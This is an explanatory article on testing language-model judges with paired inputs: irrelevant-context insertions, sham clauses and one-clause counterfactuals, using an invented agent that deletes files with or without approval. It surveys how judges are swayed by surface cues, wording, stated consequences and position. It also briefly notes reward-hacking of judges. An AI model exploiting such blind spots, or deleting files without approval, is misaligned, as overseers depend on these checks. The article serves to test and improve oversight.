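# Metamorphic testing of language-model judges with irrelevant context and one-clause counterfactuals

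## Why judges are tested with pairs of inputs

A language-model judge is a language model that evaluates an item, such as an answer, a summary or the transcript of a whole conversation, against a criterion. Its verdict may be a class such as pass or fail, a score, or a preference between two candidates. Metamorphic testing checks the judge with pairs of inputs. A tester submits an item and an edited version of it, then compares the two verdicts. The tester chooses an edit whose effect on the correct verdict is already known. The verdict should stay the same if the edit only adds irrelevant material, but should change if the edit alters the one clause that decides the case.

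Language-model judges do work that people used to do, mostly because human annotation is expensive and a judge can move from task to task without a custom metric. According to *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark for judges of cultural errors, Zheng and colleagues introduced the use of models as judges in 2023. Researchers now use judges' verdicts in place of human judgment when they compare systems on benchmarks. Developers can also use a judge's preferences to train another model, though *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that the trained model may then learn to satisfy the judge instead of doing what people value. Safety evaluations use judges too. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), a benchmark of whether models give in under pressure, relies on a judge to label each response as holding firm, partly giving way or giving way. Few people read the individual items behind such numbers,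 so if the judge responds to the wrong thing, the error goes into the published figure.

### What agreement with human labels leaves open

Researchers usually check a judge by comparing its scores with human labels on a fixed sample. In a typical example from *MetaSteer* (2026), a paper on steering language-model behaviour, one postgraduate student and GPT-4o-mini scored the same 50 outputs. Their scores had an intraclass correlation of about 0.70 (a measure of how closely two raters' scores correspond, with a maximum of 1). *MetaSteer* presents this as support for using the judge in place of people.

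A figure like that shows how closely the judge and the student agreed on 50 outputs, but not why they agreed. Suppose the better answers in a labelled set also tend to be longer. A judge that weighs the content and a judge that in effect counts words will both agree with most of the labels, so the agreement rate can't distinguish them. The two judges will disagree only on items where the better answer isn't the longer one, and the set may contain few of those.

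This problem is measurable in label sets that people use. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built predictors that read only the surface form of a text and ran them on five public label sets. The predictors reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot answer comparisons. Flipping a coin gets about half of a two-way choice right, so 55% is a slight leak and 67% a serious one. Controlling for length did not reliably help. The designers of RewardBench, another public set, had kept the preferred responses no longer than the rejected ones, but this reversed the bias, and choosing the shorter response was correct on 59.7% of pairs.

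The same paper uses this to reconcile two findings from 2026. An audit of 21 judges over roughly 541,000 judgments found almost no bias towards long answers. Another group found that a rule based only on length matched the labels in its judge-calibration set better than the judge did. Chen and colleagues argue that both results hold because answer length leaks information about the labels. If a word count can predict most of a set's labels, testing on that set is unlikely to reveal that a judge fails to read the content.

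Another weakness of human labels is that people often disagree. *Beyond Social Pressure* compared the judge with human annotation on 152 items, 30 of which were labeled by two people. Agreement was measured by kappa, which corrects for chance and usually runs from 0 to 1. On the yes-or-no question of whether the model gave way, the two people agreed with each other at 0.395, and the judge agreed with people at 0.405 to 0.469. The judge therefore did about as well as a second human would have, but agreement between the two people was low, so their labels are not a reliable standard of correctness.

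*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, found that its three model judges agreed with one another on the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning far more than its three human annotators did (an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09, on another chance-corrected scale). Yet each judge correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. These weak correlations must be partly due to the human scores, since three people who barely agree produce a noisy average that no judge could follow closely. That noise doesn't explain why the judges agreed with each other, which the study attributes to a pattern that the models share.

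To find out what a judge's verdict depends on, a tester has to change one thing in the input and see whether the verdict changes. More labels would not show this. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judges that often align closely with human preferences also relied on superficial cues, which the researchers attached to candidate answers without changing the answers.

### The oracle problem and metamorphic relations

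Software testers faced a version of this difficulty long before language models. To test a program in the ordinary way, a tester needs a test oracle, a mechanism that determines whether an output is correct. Often there is no oracle, or it is impractical to use, which is known as the oracle problem.

*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposes a way to test programs whose output is hard to check, a problem it takes from earlier work by Elaine Weyuker. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. In a large network, listing every path to check the answer is impractical. But if the connections run both ways, the shortest distance from a to b must equal the shortest distance from b to a. A tester who doesn't know the true distance can therefore run the program in both directions, and if the distances differ, the program has a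 fault.

They also wanted to get more out of tests that a program had already passed. In another of their examples, a faulty search program looks for the number 25 in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 and correctly reports position 6. The program skips an element each time it moves to the upper half of the list. New tests built from the successful one, which search for the neighbours 18 and 40, expose the fault. The one correct output gave very little evidence of how the program arrived at it, and the same is true when a judge's verdicts match its labels.

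The sine function gives the cleanest illustration, and it appears in a later review that shares the report's short title, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*. For every x,

sin(π − x) = sin x.

Suppose a program that computes sines returns 0.932 for x = 1.2 and 0.918 for x = π − 1.2. The two outputs should be equal, so the tester can tell that at least one is wrong without looking up the correct values.

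A metamorphic relation specifies how the outputs for related inputs must be related, whatever the individual outputs are. Formally, it is a relation R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ over n ≥ 2 inputs and their n outputs, where X is the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. Any correct program must satisfy it. Checking that sin x lies between −1 and 1 is a good test, but it does not use a metamorphic relation under the 2018 review's definition, because it concerns only one input at a time.

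Metamorphic testing is an obvious fit for language models. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reviews 93 studies that combine the two. It describes the oracle problem as particularly severe for these models, because a question may have many acceptable answers and requirements such as "helpful" are hard to specify exactly. *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026) stresses that a tester can define a relation once and then apply it to any number of inputs without labelling them.

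Judges that return pass or fail are in one respect easier to test with pairs of inputs than models that write free text, because the tester can compare the two verdicts directly. With free text, the tester must decide whether two differently worded outputs mean the same thing, and that decision can be wrong. With a pass/fail judge, the remaining difficulty is knowing whether the edit to the input should change the correct verdict.

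### Invariance and directional expectation

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought metamorphic relations into the routine testing of language software with a method called CheckList. It named the two kinds of relation that matter for judges. In an invariance test, the tester makes an edit that should not change the output, while in a directional expectation test the edit should change the output in a known way.

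Their examples came from software that rates the sentiment of messages to airlines. Replacing one place name with another should not affect the rating, but it did in 20.8% of tests of a commercial service from Google. Adding "You are lame." to the end of a message should not make the rating more positive, but such additions noticeably raised it in 34.6% of tests of the same service. Neither test requires anyone to label the original message.

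Suppose a judge is given the criterion "the reply tells the customer how long they have to return the product". The reply "You can return the lamp for a full refund within 30 days of delivery, using the label in the box." should pass. It is the base item, the unedited input from which the tester makes the variants.

Under an invariance relation, the verdict must stay the same when the tester adds a sentence irrelevant to the criterion, such as "Our workshop has made lamps since 1987." Under a directional expectation, the verdict must change when the tester deletes "within 30 days of delivery", because the reply no longer meets the criterion. The verdict must also change when the tester adds a time limit to a reply that lacks one. If the judge gives a score, the tester can set a weaker requirement, for instance that deleting the time limit should never raise the score.

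An edit's kind depends on whether it changes the correct verdict under the criterion in use. Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on judges, conclude that an edit's size does not determine its kind, since changing two words can reverse the correct verdict while rewriting a paragraph can leave it unchanged. They also conclude that the same edit can change kind when the criterion changes. For example, the sentence about the workshop becomes decisive under the criterion "the reply contains nothing the customer did not ask about".

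A tester needs both kinds of relation, because a judge that passes everything satisfies every invariance relation, and a judge that switched its verdict after any edit would satisfy every relation that requires a change. The same paper proves that a judge's success rate on one kind does not limit its rate on the other, and argues that earlier tests of judges had measured only invariance. The worked example in the next section shows how to build the variants and turn the verdicts into rates.

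### Where the two edits come from

Both kinds of edit are older than language-model judges. Making a small edit that changes the correct answer goes back at least to *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019). For that paper, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton paid crowd workers to revise film reviews until the opposite label applied, without unnecessary changes. One classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% on the original reviews to 55.7% on the revised ones. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner, Basmova and colleagues asked the makers of test sets to write such edits themselves, and counted a model as consistent only if it was right about every item in a cluster of near-identical items.

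Jia and Liang (2017) used an early form of the irrelevant insertion when they added distracting sentences to passages in reading tests. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, applied the idea to school arithmetic problems. To each problem they added one sentence that did not affect the answer, such as a remark about the age of somebody's father. A model still solved no more than 18% of the problems it had originally solved when it had to get them right under every insertion. Those models are long obsolete, but Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, still found significant sensitivity to such insertions.

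### What a violated relation proves, and what a satisfied one does not

If the relation is valid, a violation proves that at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, because the judge has either given different verdicts to inputs that should get the same one or given the same verdict to inputs that should get different ones. If the judge has only two possible verdicts, exactly one of the pair is wrong. The test does not show which verdict is wrong. A single violation also does not show that the edit caused the error, because language models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, even at settings meant to prevent it.

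The condition of validity matters because an invalid test can report a fault where there is none. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 metamorphic tests on three language models, and when they examined 937 of the reported violations by hand, only around 62% were real faults. In many of the rest, the edit had accidentally changed the meaning or both outputs were acceptable. In an example from the survey by Zheng and colleagues, changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent" should not alter a label of positive, neutral or negative. But on a scale of one to five stars, "excellent" plausibly deserves more than "good", so a judge would be right to raise its score.

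A satisfied relation proves much less than a violated one. A program that returned 0.5 for every input would satisfy sin(π − x) = sin x. A judge that wrongly fails the lamp reply, and fails it again after the sentence about the workshop is added, satisfies the invariance relation with two wrong verdicts. The relation that demands a change can also hide errors. If a judge fails the reply with the time limit and passes the reply without it, the verdict changes as required, but both verdicts are wrong. Catching these errors requires knowing the correct verdicts, so labels are still useful. Gardner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own edits, which can show that a model's decision boundary is wrong but cannot confirm that it is right.

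Using several different relations brings metamorphic testing closer to a full oracle. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment on six conventional programs in which, on average, three to six diverse relations per program were enough to reveal at least 90% of the faults that a full oracle could detect. The figure is probably optimistic for judges, whose criteria are written in ordinary language and lack the exact specifications those programs had.

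## One judge tested step by step

This section uses one invented example throughout. A company lets an agent (a language model that can carry out actions on a computer) tidy its employees' laptops. The agent has one rule, which is that it must have the user's approval before deleting files. A judge receives the transcript of each session and returns pass if the agent followed the rule and fail if it did not.

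The base item is the transcript of a Thursday session. A user asks the agent to free some disk space, and the agent lists fourteen old log files and asks whether to delete them. The user writes "yes, delete them", and the agent deletes them a few seconds later. The correct verdict is pass.

### Building the variants

A tester makes three variants of this transcript. A fourth comes from another session, in which a user asked the agent to find duplicate photos and the agent deleted them without asking.

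| Input | What the user writes | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Base item | "yes, delete them" | pass |
| Irrelevant-context variant | "yes, delete them", after an earlier exchange about trains | pass |
| Sham clause | "yes, delete them, I am in Lisbon today" | pass |
| Forward counterfactual | "yes, delete them, no, wait until Monday" | fail |
| Second base item | "find the duplicate photos" | fail |
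| Reverse counterfactual | "find the duplicate photos and delete them" | pass |

For the irrelevant-context variant, the tester inserts an exchange near the start in which the user asks when the next train to Porto leaves and the agent answers. This leaves the request, the approval and the deletion unchanged. The tester could also add something closer to the subject, such as a remark that log files are plain text. *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), a method for varying reasoning questions, uses both kinds of addition. It either has a model write two sentences on the question's topic that don't affect the answer, or copies in the description of an unrelated problem. An addition on the same topic is probably the harder test, but it is also more likely to change the correct verdict by accident, as happened with some edits to scientific claims.

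The forward counterfactual turns an item that should pass into one that should fail. The user now withdraws the approval in the same message, and the agent deletes the files anyway. The tester has to check that, given the rest of the transcript, the new clause determines the verdict. If the transcript did not show that the agent deleted the files on a Thursday, a reader could think the agent had waited until Monday, and the correct verdict would be unclear.

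The sham clause has the same position and about the same length as the decisive clause, but no bearing on approval. It shows how often the judge changes its verdict just because the user's reply has a few extra words. A stricter sham would also reuse words from the decisive clause, as in "yes, delete them, no need to wait until Monday". A judge that reacts to the words "no" and "wait" would fail this transcript too, even though the user has approved the deletion.

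In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used a control of this kind, and it changed the interpretation of a result. They tested eight judges that return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. To look for prejudice, they added a note giving one of two AI assistants an identity, such as "refugee". At the median, these notes changed about 3 verdicts in 100 beyond those that changed by chance. The control, a note with the identity "software engineer", changed about 4. The judges were reacting to the presence of a note, and without the control the 3 in 100 could have been mistaken for prejudice against the groups named.

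The reverse counterfactual turns an item that should fail into one that should pass. In the photo session the user asked only for a search, so the deletion broke the rule. Once the tester adds "and delete them" to the request, the user has approved the deletion in advance.

The names "forward" and "reverse" are not standard. Studies usually use the terms "label flips" (*Truth or Twist?*, 2025) or "desired flips" (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2026), and they often do not separate the two directions. In *Truth or Twist?*, even the model closest to human participants differed from them by 22.78% on average in how often it found that a label had flipped, which is a reason to let people decide whether an edit has changed the correct verdict.

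### Why the test needs both directions

A judge that leans towards one verdict can seem sensitive to edits in one direction and insensitive to edits in the other. In an extreme case, a judge ignores the transcripts and passes 90% of them at random. Suppose the tester keeps only the base items that this judge happens to get right. Its verdict will then change correctly after 10% of forward edits, which should turn a pass into a fail, and after 90% of reverse edits, which should turn a fail into a pass. A tester who made only reverse edits would report that the judge was excellent. Sham clauses would reveal the problem, because they would also reverse 90% of its verdicts on the failing transcripts.

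Real judges can lean toward acceptance for reasons as trivial as the mix of examples in their prompts. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) studied a judge of answers to questions about videos, whose prompt contained a few examples that had already been judged. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted 86.0% of the answers in one set and 83.0% in another, 29.5 and 19.5 points above the human consensus. When most were rejections, its acceptance rate stayed within 1.5 points of the consensus. A tester therefore could not have predicted the judge's lean from the balance of the examples alone.

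One-sided sensitivity can also come from reading the rule too narrowly. A judge might in effect pass a transcript only if the agent asked before deleting and the user did not refuse. This judge gives the right verdict on both base items in the table and on the forward counterfactual, where the user refuses. But it wrongly fails the reverse counterfactual, where the agent never asked because the user had already told it to delete the photos. If the test used only forward edits, this judge would get a perfect result.

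The reverse counterfactual has to start from a different transcript, one that was a violation to begin with. Deleting "no, wait until Monday" from the forward counterfactual turns a fail back into a pass, but only by restoring the base item. A judge without memory sees the same two inputs in the other order and, apart from random variation, returns the same two verdicts. Counting them again would double the apparent sample size without adding any evidence.

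### Invariance, sensitivity and correct flips

Three rates summarise the verdicts. Chen and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on judges, define the first two:

S = (verdict-preserving edits after which the judge keeps its verdict) ÷ (all verdict-preserving edits)

R = (verdict-changing edits after which the judge changes its verdict) ÷ (all verdict-changing edits)

S measures invariance and R measures sensitivity. The third measure, the correct-flip rate, is the share of verdict-changing pairs on which the judge is right about both members. R is higher than the correct-flip rate whenever the judge gets both members of some pairs wrong, because R also counts those changes.

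The difference can be large. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, one small model wrote two answers to each conversation, one meant to satisfy a requirement and one meant to violate it, and another small model judged each answer separately. The pairs were whole answers rather than one-clause edits, but the results are counted the same way. Of 493 pairs, the judge was right about both answers in 37.7% and wrong about both in 17.8%. In the rest, it gave both answers the same verdict. R was therefore about 56% and the correct-flip rate under 38%. A judge that tossed a coin for every answer would average 50% and 25%, so this judge was not far above chance on either measure.

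R needs S as a control, because a judge that changes its verdict after any edit has R = 1 but S = 0. At the other extreme, a judge that never changes its verdict has R = 0 and S = 1. A judge that sees one transcript at a time can't tell whether the transcript has been edited, so it couldn't react to every edit, but it could come close by reacting to any slightly odd phrasing. Chen and colleagues therefore always report R with S, and they call the result uninterpretable if S falls below a minimum they set in advance.

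They also argue that no single number can separate a valid judge from a broken one, which seems too strong. The simple average of S and R gives both extreme judges 0.5, so requiring an average of 0.6 would exclude both. A better objection is that an average hides the kind of error. A judge could average 0.75 by ignoring all irrelevant material but also half the decisive clauses, or by responding to every decisive clause but also changing half its verdicts when irrelevant material is added.

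### Results on 200 transcripts

Suppose the tester now builds the variants for 100 transcripts that should pass and 100 that should fail, all of which the judge classified correctly at first. The tester also resubmits every transcript unchanged, and the repeat baseline is how often the verdict changes. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, which show roughly what underlying rates are compatible with each count.

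| Second input | Verdicts that changed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical transcript | 6 of 200 | 3% | 1% to 6% |
| Irrelevant context | 14 of 200 | 7% | 4% to 11% |
| Sham clause | 12 of 200 | 6% | 3% to 10% |
| Forward counterfactual | 82 of 100 | 82% | 73% to 88% |
| Reverse counterfactual | 58 of 100 | 58% | 48% to 67% |

The judge kept its verdict after 374 of the 400 verdict-preserving edits, so S is 0.935. It changed its verdict after 140 of the 200 verdict-changing edits, so R is 0.70. Because it was right about every base item, each of those 140 changes was to the correct verdict, and the correct-flip rate is also 0.70.

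The 3% in the first row is noise, because the input was identical. Up to about 3 of the 7 points in the second row may therefore also be noise. The other 4 points suggest that extra text alone sometimes changes the verdict, but 200 transcripts are too few to be sure. The strength of the evidence depends on how many of the same verdicts changed in both rows. If the six that changed on repetition are among the fourteen that changed with added context, the context changed eight more and undid none, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. If the two groups do not overlap, a split at least as uneven as fourteen to six would happen by chance about one time in nine.

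The sham clauses changed 6% of verdicts, about as many as the longer exchange about trains, so added words do not seem to affect this judge's verdicts more in the decisive position than elsewhere. In the forward edits, noise, extra length and a new clause in the user's reply can therefore together account for about 6 of the 82 points. The other 76 depend on the clause's wording, but they do not yet prove that the judge follows its meaning. The judge might be reacting to the word "no", and only the stricter sham could rule that out.

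The judge passed unapproved deletions in the 18 forward edits it missed. In the 42 reverse edits it missed, it reported approved deletions as violations. The first error is rarer here but more serious for a company that uses the judge to catch violations.

The gap between the two directions is 24 points, with an uncertainty range of about 12 to 36, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The judge may lean towards failing transcripts in general. If so, the sham clauses should change passes to fails more often than fails to passes. If the twelve sham changes split evenly, six in each direction, that is weak evidence against a general lean, and makes it more likely that the judge recognises approval only when it answers the agent's question. The tester can test this with failing transcripts in which the agent did ask but deleted the files before the user replied. If adding an approval to those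 transcripts changes nearly every verdict, the missing question explains the gap.

### What the selection of base items does to the rates

Keeping only the transcripts that the judge classified correctly makes the table easy to read, since every change is then either a correct response or an error. But it also makes the judge look better than it is. Suppose the tester went through 160 passing transcripts to find 100 that the judge passed, and 125 failing ones to find 100 that it failed. The 85 discarded transcripts can't yield correct flips, because the judge was wrong about the first member of each pair. The correct-flip rate is therefore 140 ÷ 285, or 49%, over all the pairs, instead of 70% over the 200 that were kept.

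The selection also distorts the comparison between directions. Over all pairs, the judge gets 82 of 160 forward cases right (51%) and 58 of 125 reverse cases (46%), a gap of 5 points rather than the 24 found after filtering. This judge has trouble recognising approved deletions. In the forward test, the approved deletion is in the base item, so the selection removes the transcripts on which the judge fails. In the reverse test, it is in the edited item, so those failures remain. A tester who filters the base items should therefore report how many were discarded in each direction, or give the correct-flip rate over all pairs next to the filtered one.

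A noisy judge creates a smaller problem. If it passes a borderline transcript half the time, that transcript may enter the sample because the judge happened to be right on the first run. The verdict may then change on the second run regardless of the edit. The repeat baseline captures such changes if the repeated verdict comes from a new run made after selection.

### How much judges disagree with themselves

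The invented baseline of 3% is realistic for current judges. Lukassen and colleagues submitted 972 comparisons twice to each of their judges, including five general-purpose language models from 2026. On the second run, these five changed between about 2% and 9% of their verdicts on varied user questions, and between 0.4% and 3% on mathematics and science questions.

Older models did worse on close comparisons. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two OpenAI models 29 questions, each with two good answers, fifty times. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the majority verdict for that question, with an average of 2.9% on about half the questions and 23.6% on the rest. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the output, and setting it to zero reduced the overall average to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other. Yagubyan also varied the order of the answers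 from run to run, so some of the disagreement may be due to order rather than chance.

Yagubyan's rate cannot be compared directly with a repeat baseline, because it measures the share of runs that depart from the majority verdict, while the baseline measures how often two runs differ from each other. If a judge with two possible verdicts departs from its majority verdict on an item with probability f, two runs will differ with probability 2f(1 − f). When f is 10%, the repeat baseline is 18%.

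Lukassen and colleagues take the share of verdicts that change after an edit, subtract the share that change on repetition alone, and call the result the excess. Subtracting this baseline can change how judges rank. The median model that returns probabilities looked more robust than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests by raw changes, but in only three by the excess. Its raw advantage came mostly from rarely changing a verdict by chance.

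### Rewording measured against repetition

The largest test built around this subtraction changes the wording of the instruction and keeps the item the same. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items from existing collections with human labels. Each item came with two instructions that were meant to be equivalent, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge received each version twice. The score is the rate of agreement between the two wordings minus the rate of agreement between identical submissions.

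Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The average drop was 0.181 for rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, 0.057 for deciding whether a statement was true, 0.045 for choosing the better of two answers, and 0.034 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Bellibatlu and colleagues had set 0.02 as the smallest drop that matters in practice. They did not count models from the same developer as independent evidence, because such models are likely to share weaknesses. On that basis, only the drops for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded the threshold.

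Much of the loss on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to differ from itself than a yes-or-no question does. Reducing the ratings to high and low cut the loss from 0.181 to 0.074. It was still the largest of the four losses, but only by about a third.

The subtraction has a trap, because it can make a noisy judge look stable. One version of DeepSeek V4 Flash gave the same coherence rating to 63.0% of identical submissions and 62.8% of reworded ones. Its loss is only 0.002, but a judge that contradicts itself on more than a third of identical inputs is not stable. The formula behind the score explains this. When there are only two possible verdicts, and a judge passes an item with probability p under one wording and q under the other, the expected contribution of that item is

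−(p − q)².

Suppose rewording lowers the pass rate by 30 points. If it completely reverses the verdict on 30% of items, the loss is 0.30. If it lowers the probability of a pass from 1 to 0.7 on every item, the loss is 0.3², or 0.09, because most of the effect appears as disagreement between repeats. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret a result when agreement between identical submissions is below 0.90. This excluded 11 of 98 combinations of judge and task. The invented judge, at 0.97, would meet this threshold.

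The baseline must also come from the same set-up as the test. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the coherence task both through a direct connection and inside agent software that sent items in batches of fifty. In the agent software, agreement between wordings was lower (0.560, down from 0.792), but agreement between identical submissions fell further, from 0.998 to 0.684. The apparent effect of rewording, which is the difference between these two agreement scores, therefore shrank from 0.206 to 0.124.

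*JudgeSense* measures only invariance, so a consistently wrong judge can get a perfect score. An earlier version, since withdrawn, made this worse by always placing the correct candidate first, so it could not distinguish a perfect judge from one that always chose the first candidate. The new version presents both orders and reports accuracy separately. It still assumes that the paired instructions ask for the same judgment, which no independent reader checked for this release. It also includes no OpenAI models.

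### Numerical scores

If the judge in the example rated compliance from 1 to 10 instead of passing or failing a transcript, requiring identical scores would be too strict. The tester needs a tolerance t, the largest difference that noise could plausibly produce. Writing s for the score of the base item and s′ for the score of the variant, the relations become

|s′ − s| ≤ t for irrelevant context and sham clauses,

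s′ < s − t for forward counterfactuals,

s′ > s + t for reverse counterfactuals.

The tolerance should come from repeated scores of identical inputs. In Yagubyan's data, repeated scores on a 10-point scale had a standard deviation of about 0.6, which gives a single score a margin of about 1.2 points either way. A metamorphic test compares two scores, each with its own noise, so the margin for their difference is √2 times larger, or about 1.7 points. Averaging four runs of each input would halve that margin. The answers in Yagubyan's data averaged above 9, close to the top of the scale, so testers should measure the tolerance on their own items instead of using this one.

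Scores can also reveal effects that don't change the verdict. When Lukassen and colleagues repeated a prompt unchanged, the judge's probability moved by 0.003 for the median model. Four kinds of irrelevant cue, including an emotional tone and a claim that most people prefer one answer, moved it by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without changing the verdict. A pass/fail test would have counted the relation as satisfied in all of these cases. These shifts may not matter to a company that only counts violations, but they would if the score were used as a reward for training another model.

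When a judge gives a score, the tester can also choose the cut-off for passing, and moving it trades invariance against sensitivity. A fair comparison of two judges therefore has to match them on either invariance or sensitivity, as Chen and colleagues did with judges of scientific claims.

### Pairwise preferences

A judge may instead see two transcripts and choose the one in which the agent followed the rule better. The simplest relation is then to swap their places. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) records a preference for the first item as 1, for the second as −1 and a tie as 0. For a perfectly consistent judge, the result for items i and j must be the opposite of the result for j and i:

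y(i, j) = −y(j, i).

When the two transcripts swap places, the recorded answer has to change so that the preferred transcript stays the same. The judges of 2026 are much better at this than earlier ones. In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, swapping changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond chance for the five recent language models, compared with 37 and 21 for two models from 2024. All eight models that return probabilities were still biased by position.

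Irrelevant context and sham clauses work as before, and should leave the preference unchanged whichever transcript they are added to. The decisive edit has to make the better transcript worse than the other one. If only one agent had approval, withdrawing it leaves two violations and no clearly correct preference. The tester could instead pair the log-file session with one in which the user approved the deletion of thirteen files and the agent deleted fourteen. The log-file agent did better at first, but once "no, wait until Monday" is added, it has deleted fourteen files without approval and the other agent only one, so the preference should reverse.

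Tests of comparisons also need to add irrelevant material to the better answer in some trials and the worse answer in others, much as a pass/fail test needs both directions. Lukassen and colleagues attached invented citations to answers. The accuracy of the median probability-returning model rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better answer. These models tended to choose the answer without the citation, which would have looked like an improvement in a test that put citations only on the worse answers.

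## Information that should not count: stakes, earlier scores and facts about the parties

The exchange about trains in the worked example is easy to ignore because it has nothing to do with whether the agent had approval. In practice, a judge's prompt may contain information that is harder to ignore, such as what will happen to a system that fails, what an earlier grader decided, or who the people in a case are. Four groups of researchers have changed only such information while keeping the substance of a case fixed.

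### Three kinds of added text

A tester could put any of these three sentences before the transcript about the log files. "This session took place on the third floor" is inert, because it gives no reason for either verdict. "The company will switch off any agent that fails" is irrelevant under the rule, because it has no bearing on whether the user approved the deletion, but it might make a grader reluctant to return a fail. "A colleague has reviewed this session and found a violation" is something a reasonable grader might use, since a careful person would probably reread the transcript and might give the colleague's opinion some weight.

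A control should contain only inert text. In the worked example, the forward counterfactual changed 82% of verdicts and the sham clause changed 6%, a difference of 76 points. If a suggestive sham had changed 20%, the difference would have been only 62 points. That would have understated the judge's sensitivity to the decisive clause, because the 20% would have included the effect of a bias as well as distraction.

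Testing a judge with inert text alone can make it look more invariant than it is. A judge might ignore every remark about trains and still pass bad work when told that a fail would get the agent switched off. Suggestive text therefore needs a separate test, with its own invariance rate and inert control. For a sentence saying that a fail would get the agent switched off, a suitable control would be "The company will store the result of every check in Lisbon".

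The tester has to decide what the judge should do with the colleague's opinion before using it for either purpose. If the instructions tell the judge to disregard earlier reviews, the opinion is irrelevant by rule and the verdict should stay the same. If they don't, a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake.

### Telling the judge what its verdict will do

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges what would happen to the model whose answers they were grading. They collected 1,520 answers to prompts from two safety test sets, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions. The answers were clearly safe, borderline, openly harmful, or refusals. Three judges (Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1) labelled each answer safe or unsafe under four prompts. One prompt mentioned no consequences. Each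 of the others described one consequence: low-scoring models would be retrained, low-scoring models would be permanently withdrawn, or high-scoring models would be released to millions of users.

The largest shift in the main results came from R1 on borderline HarmBench answers. It labelled 33.1% of them unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences, and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide deployment. Gupta and colleagues conclude that all three judges become lenient, and report that the share of unsafe labels fell or stayed the same in 58 of 72 comparisons on the two safety sets.

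The detailed results support a weaker claim. The share fell in 46 comparisons, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Most of the leniency was on HarmBench, where the share fell in 30 of 36 comparisons. On WildGuard, it fell in 16 and rose in 13. The comparisons are not independent, because all three consequences share one baseline run. If that run happened to contain a few extra unsafe labels, all three comparisons would shift towards leniency. On MT-Bench, the judges labelled refusals unsafe more often in all nine comparisons, so stating the stakes did not always make them more lenient.

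The test also had no inert control, since the baseline prompt just omitted the paragraph about consequences, which began with the words "important context" in capitals. Gupta and colleagues had expected judges to be stricter when told that high scores would send a model to millions of users. Instead, the share of unsafe labels fell in 12 comparisons and rose in 8. They suggest that training has taught models to avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important. It is at least as plausible that the judges reacted to having an extra paragraph, as the judges tested by Lukassen and colleagues reacted to a note that mentioned a software engineer. Repeating the test with a paragraph about where the results are stored would help decide between these explanations.

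Some of the leniency improved the verdicts. Qwen's false alarms on clearly safe HarmBench answers fell from 10.0% to 7.3% with each of the three consequences, but the share of openly harmful answers it caught also fell, from 96.0% to 92.0%, with two of them. A tester who recorded only the direction of the shift would count both changes as the same bias.

Gupta and colleagues also searched R1's written reasoning for any mention of the consequences. They found none in 4,560 judgments and conclude that reading a judge's reasoning can't reveal this bias. But the search itself may have failed, because its terms included "consequence" and "production", which should turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful text. *The Silent Judge* supports the general point better. It attached source and date labels to fixed answers, which shifted the verdicts of both judges tested, but the judges'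 written justifications almost never mentioned the labels.

### Facts about the parties in a court case

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) asked 16 models to sentence defendants in Chinese criminal cases, using 1,100 court documents. They chose 65 facts that should not affect the sentence, including the defendant's gender, the victim's religion and whether the court broadcast the trial online. Together, these facts could take 161 values, so the full set has 161 × 1,100 = 177,100 versions of the cases.

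The comparison is better controlled than one between prompts with and without an extra paragraph, because every version states the fact and only its value differs, as in "Defendant is male" and "Defendant is female". Extra text therefore can't explain a difference between the sentences imposed.

Which facts are legally irrelevant depends on the crime. Hu and colleagues excluded bribery and similar offences from their test of the defendant's occupation because an official's position may legitimately affect the sentence. They also excluded defendants under 18 or over 75 from the test of age. The same edit to a defendant's occupation can therefore preserve the correct verdict in a burglary case but change it in a bribery case.

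Some facts that the rule excludes are still informative. Higher courts usually handle more serious cases, so a model trained on court records could treat a higher court as a sign of a more serious crime. The court's level was one of the facts that most often affected the sentence. It would be reasonable to use it to predict real sentences, but not to decide one, because a judge has to sentence a defendant for what he did.

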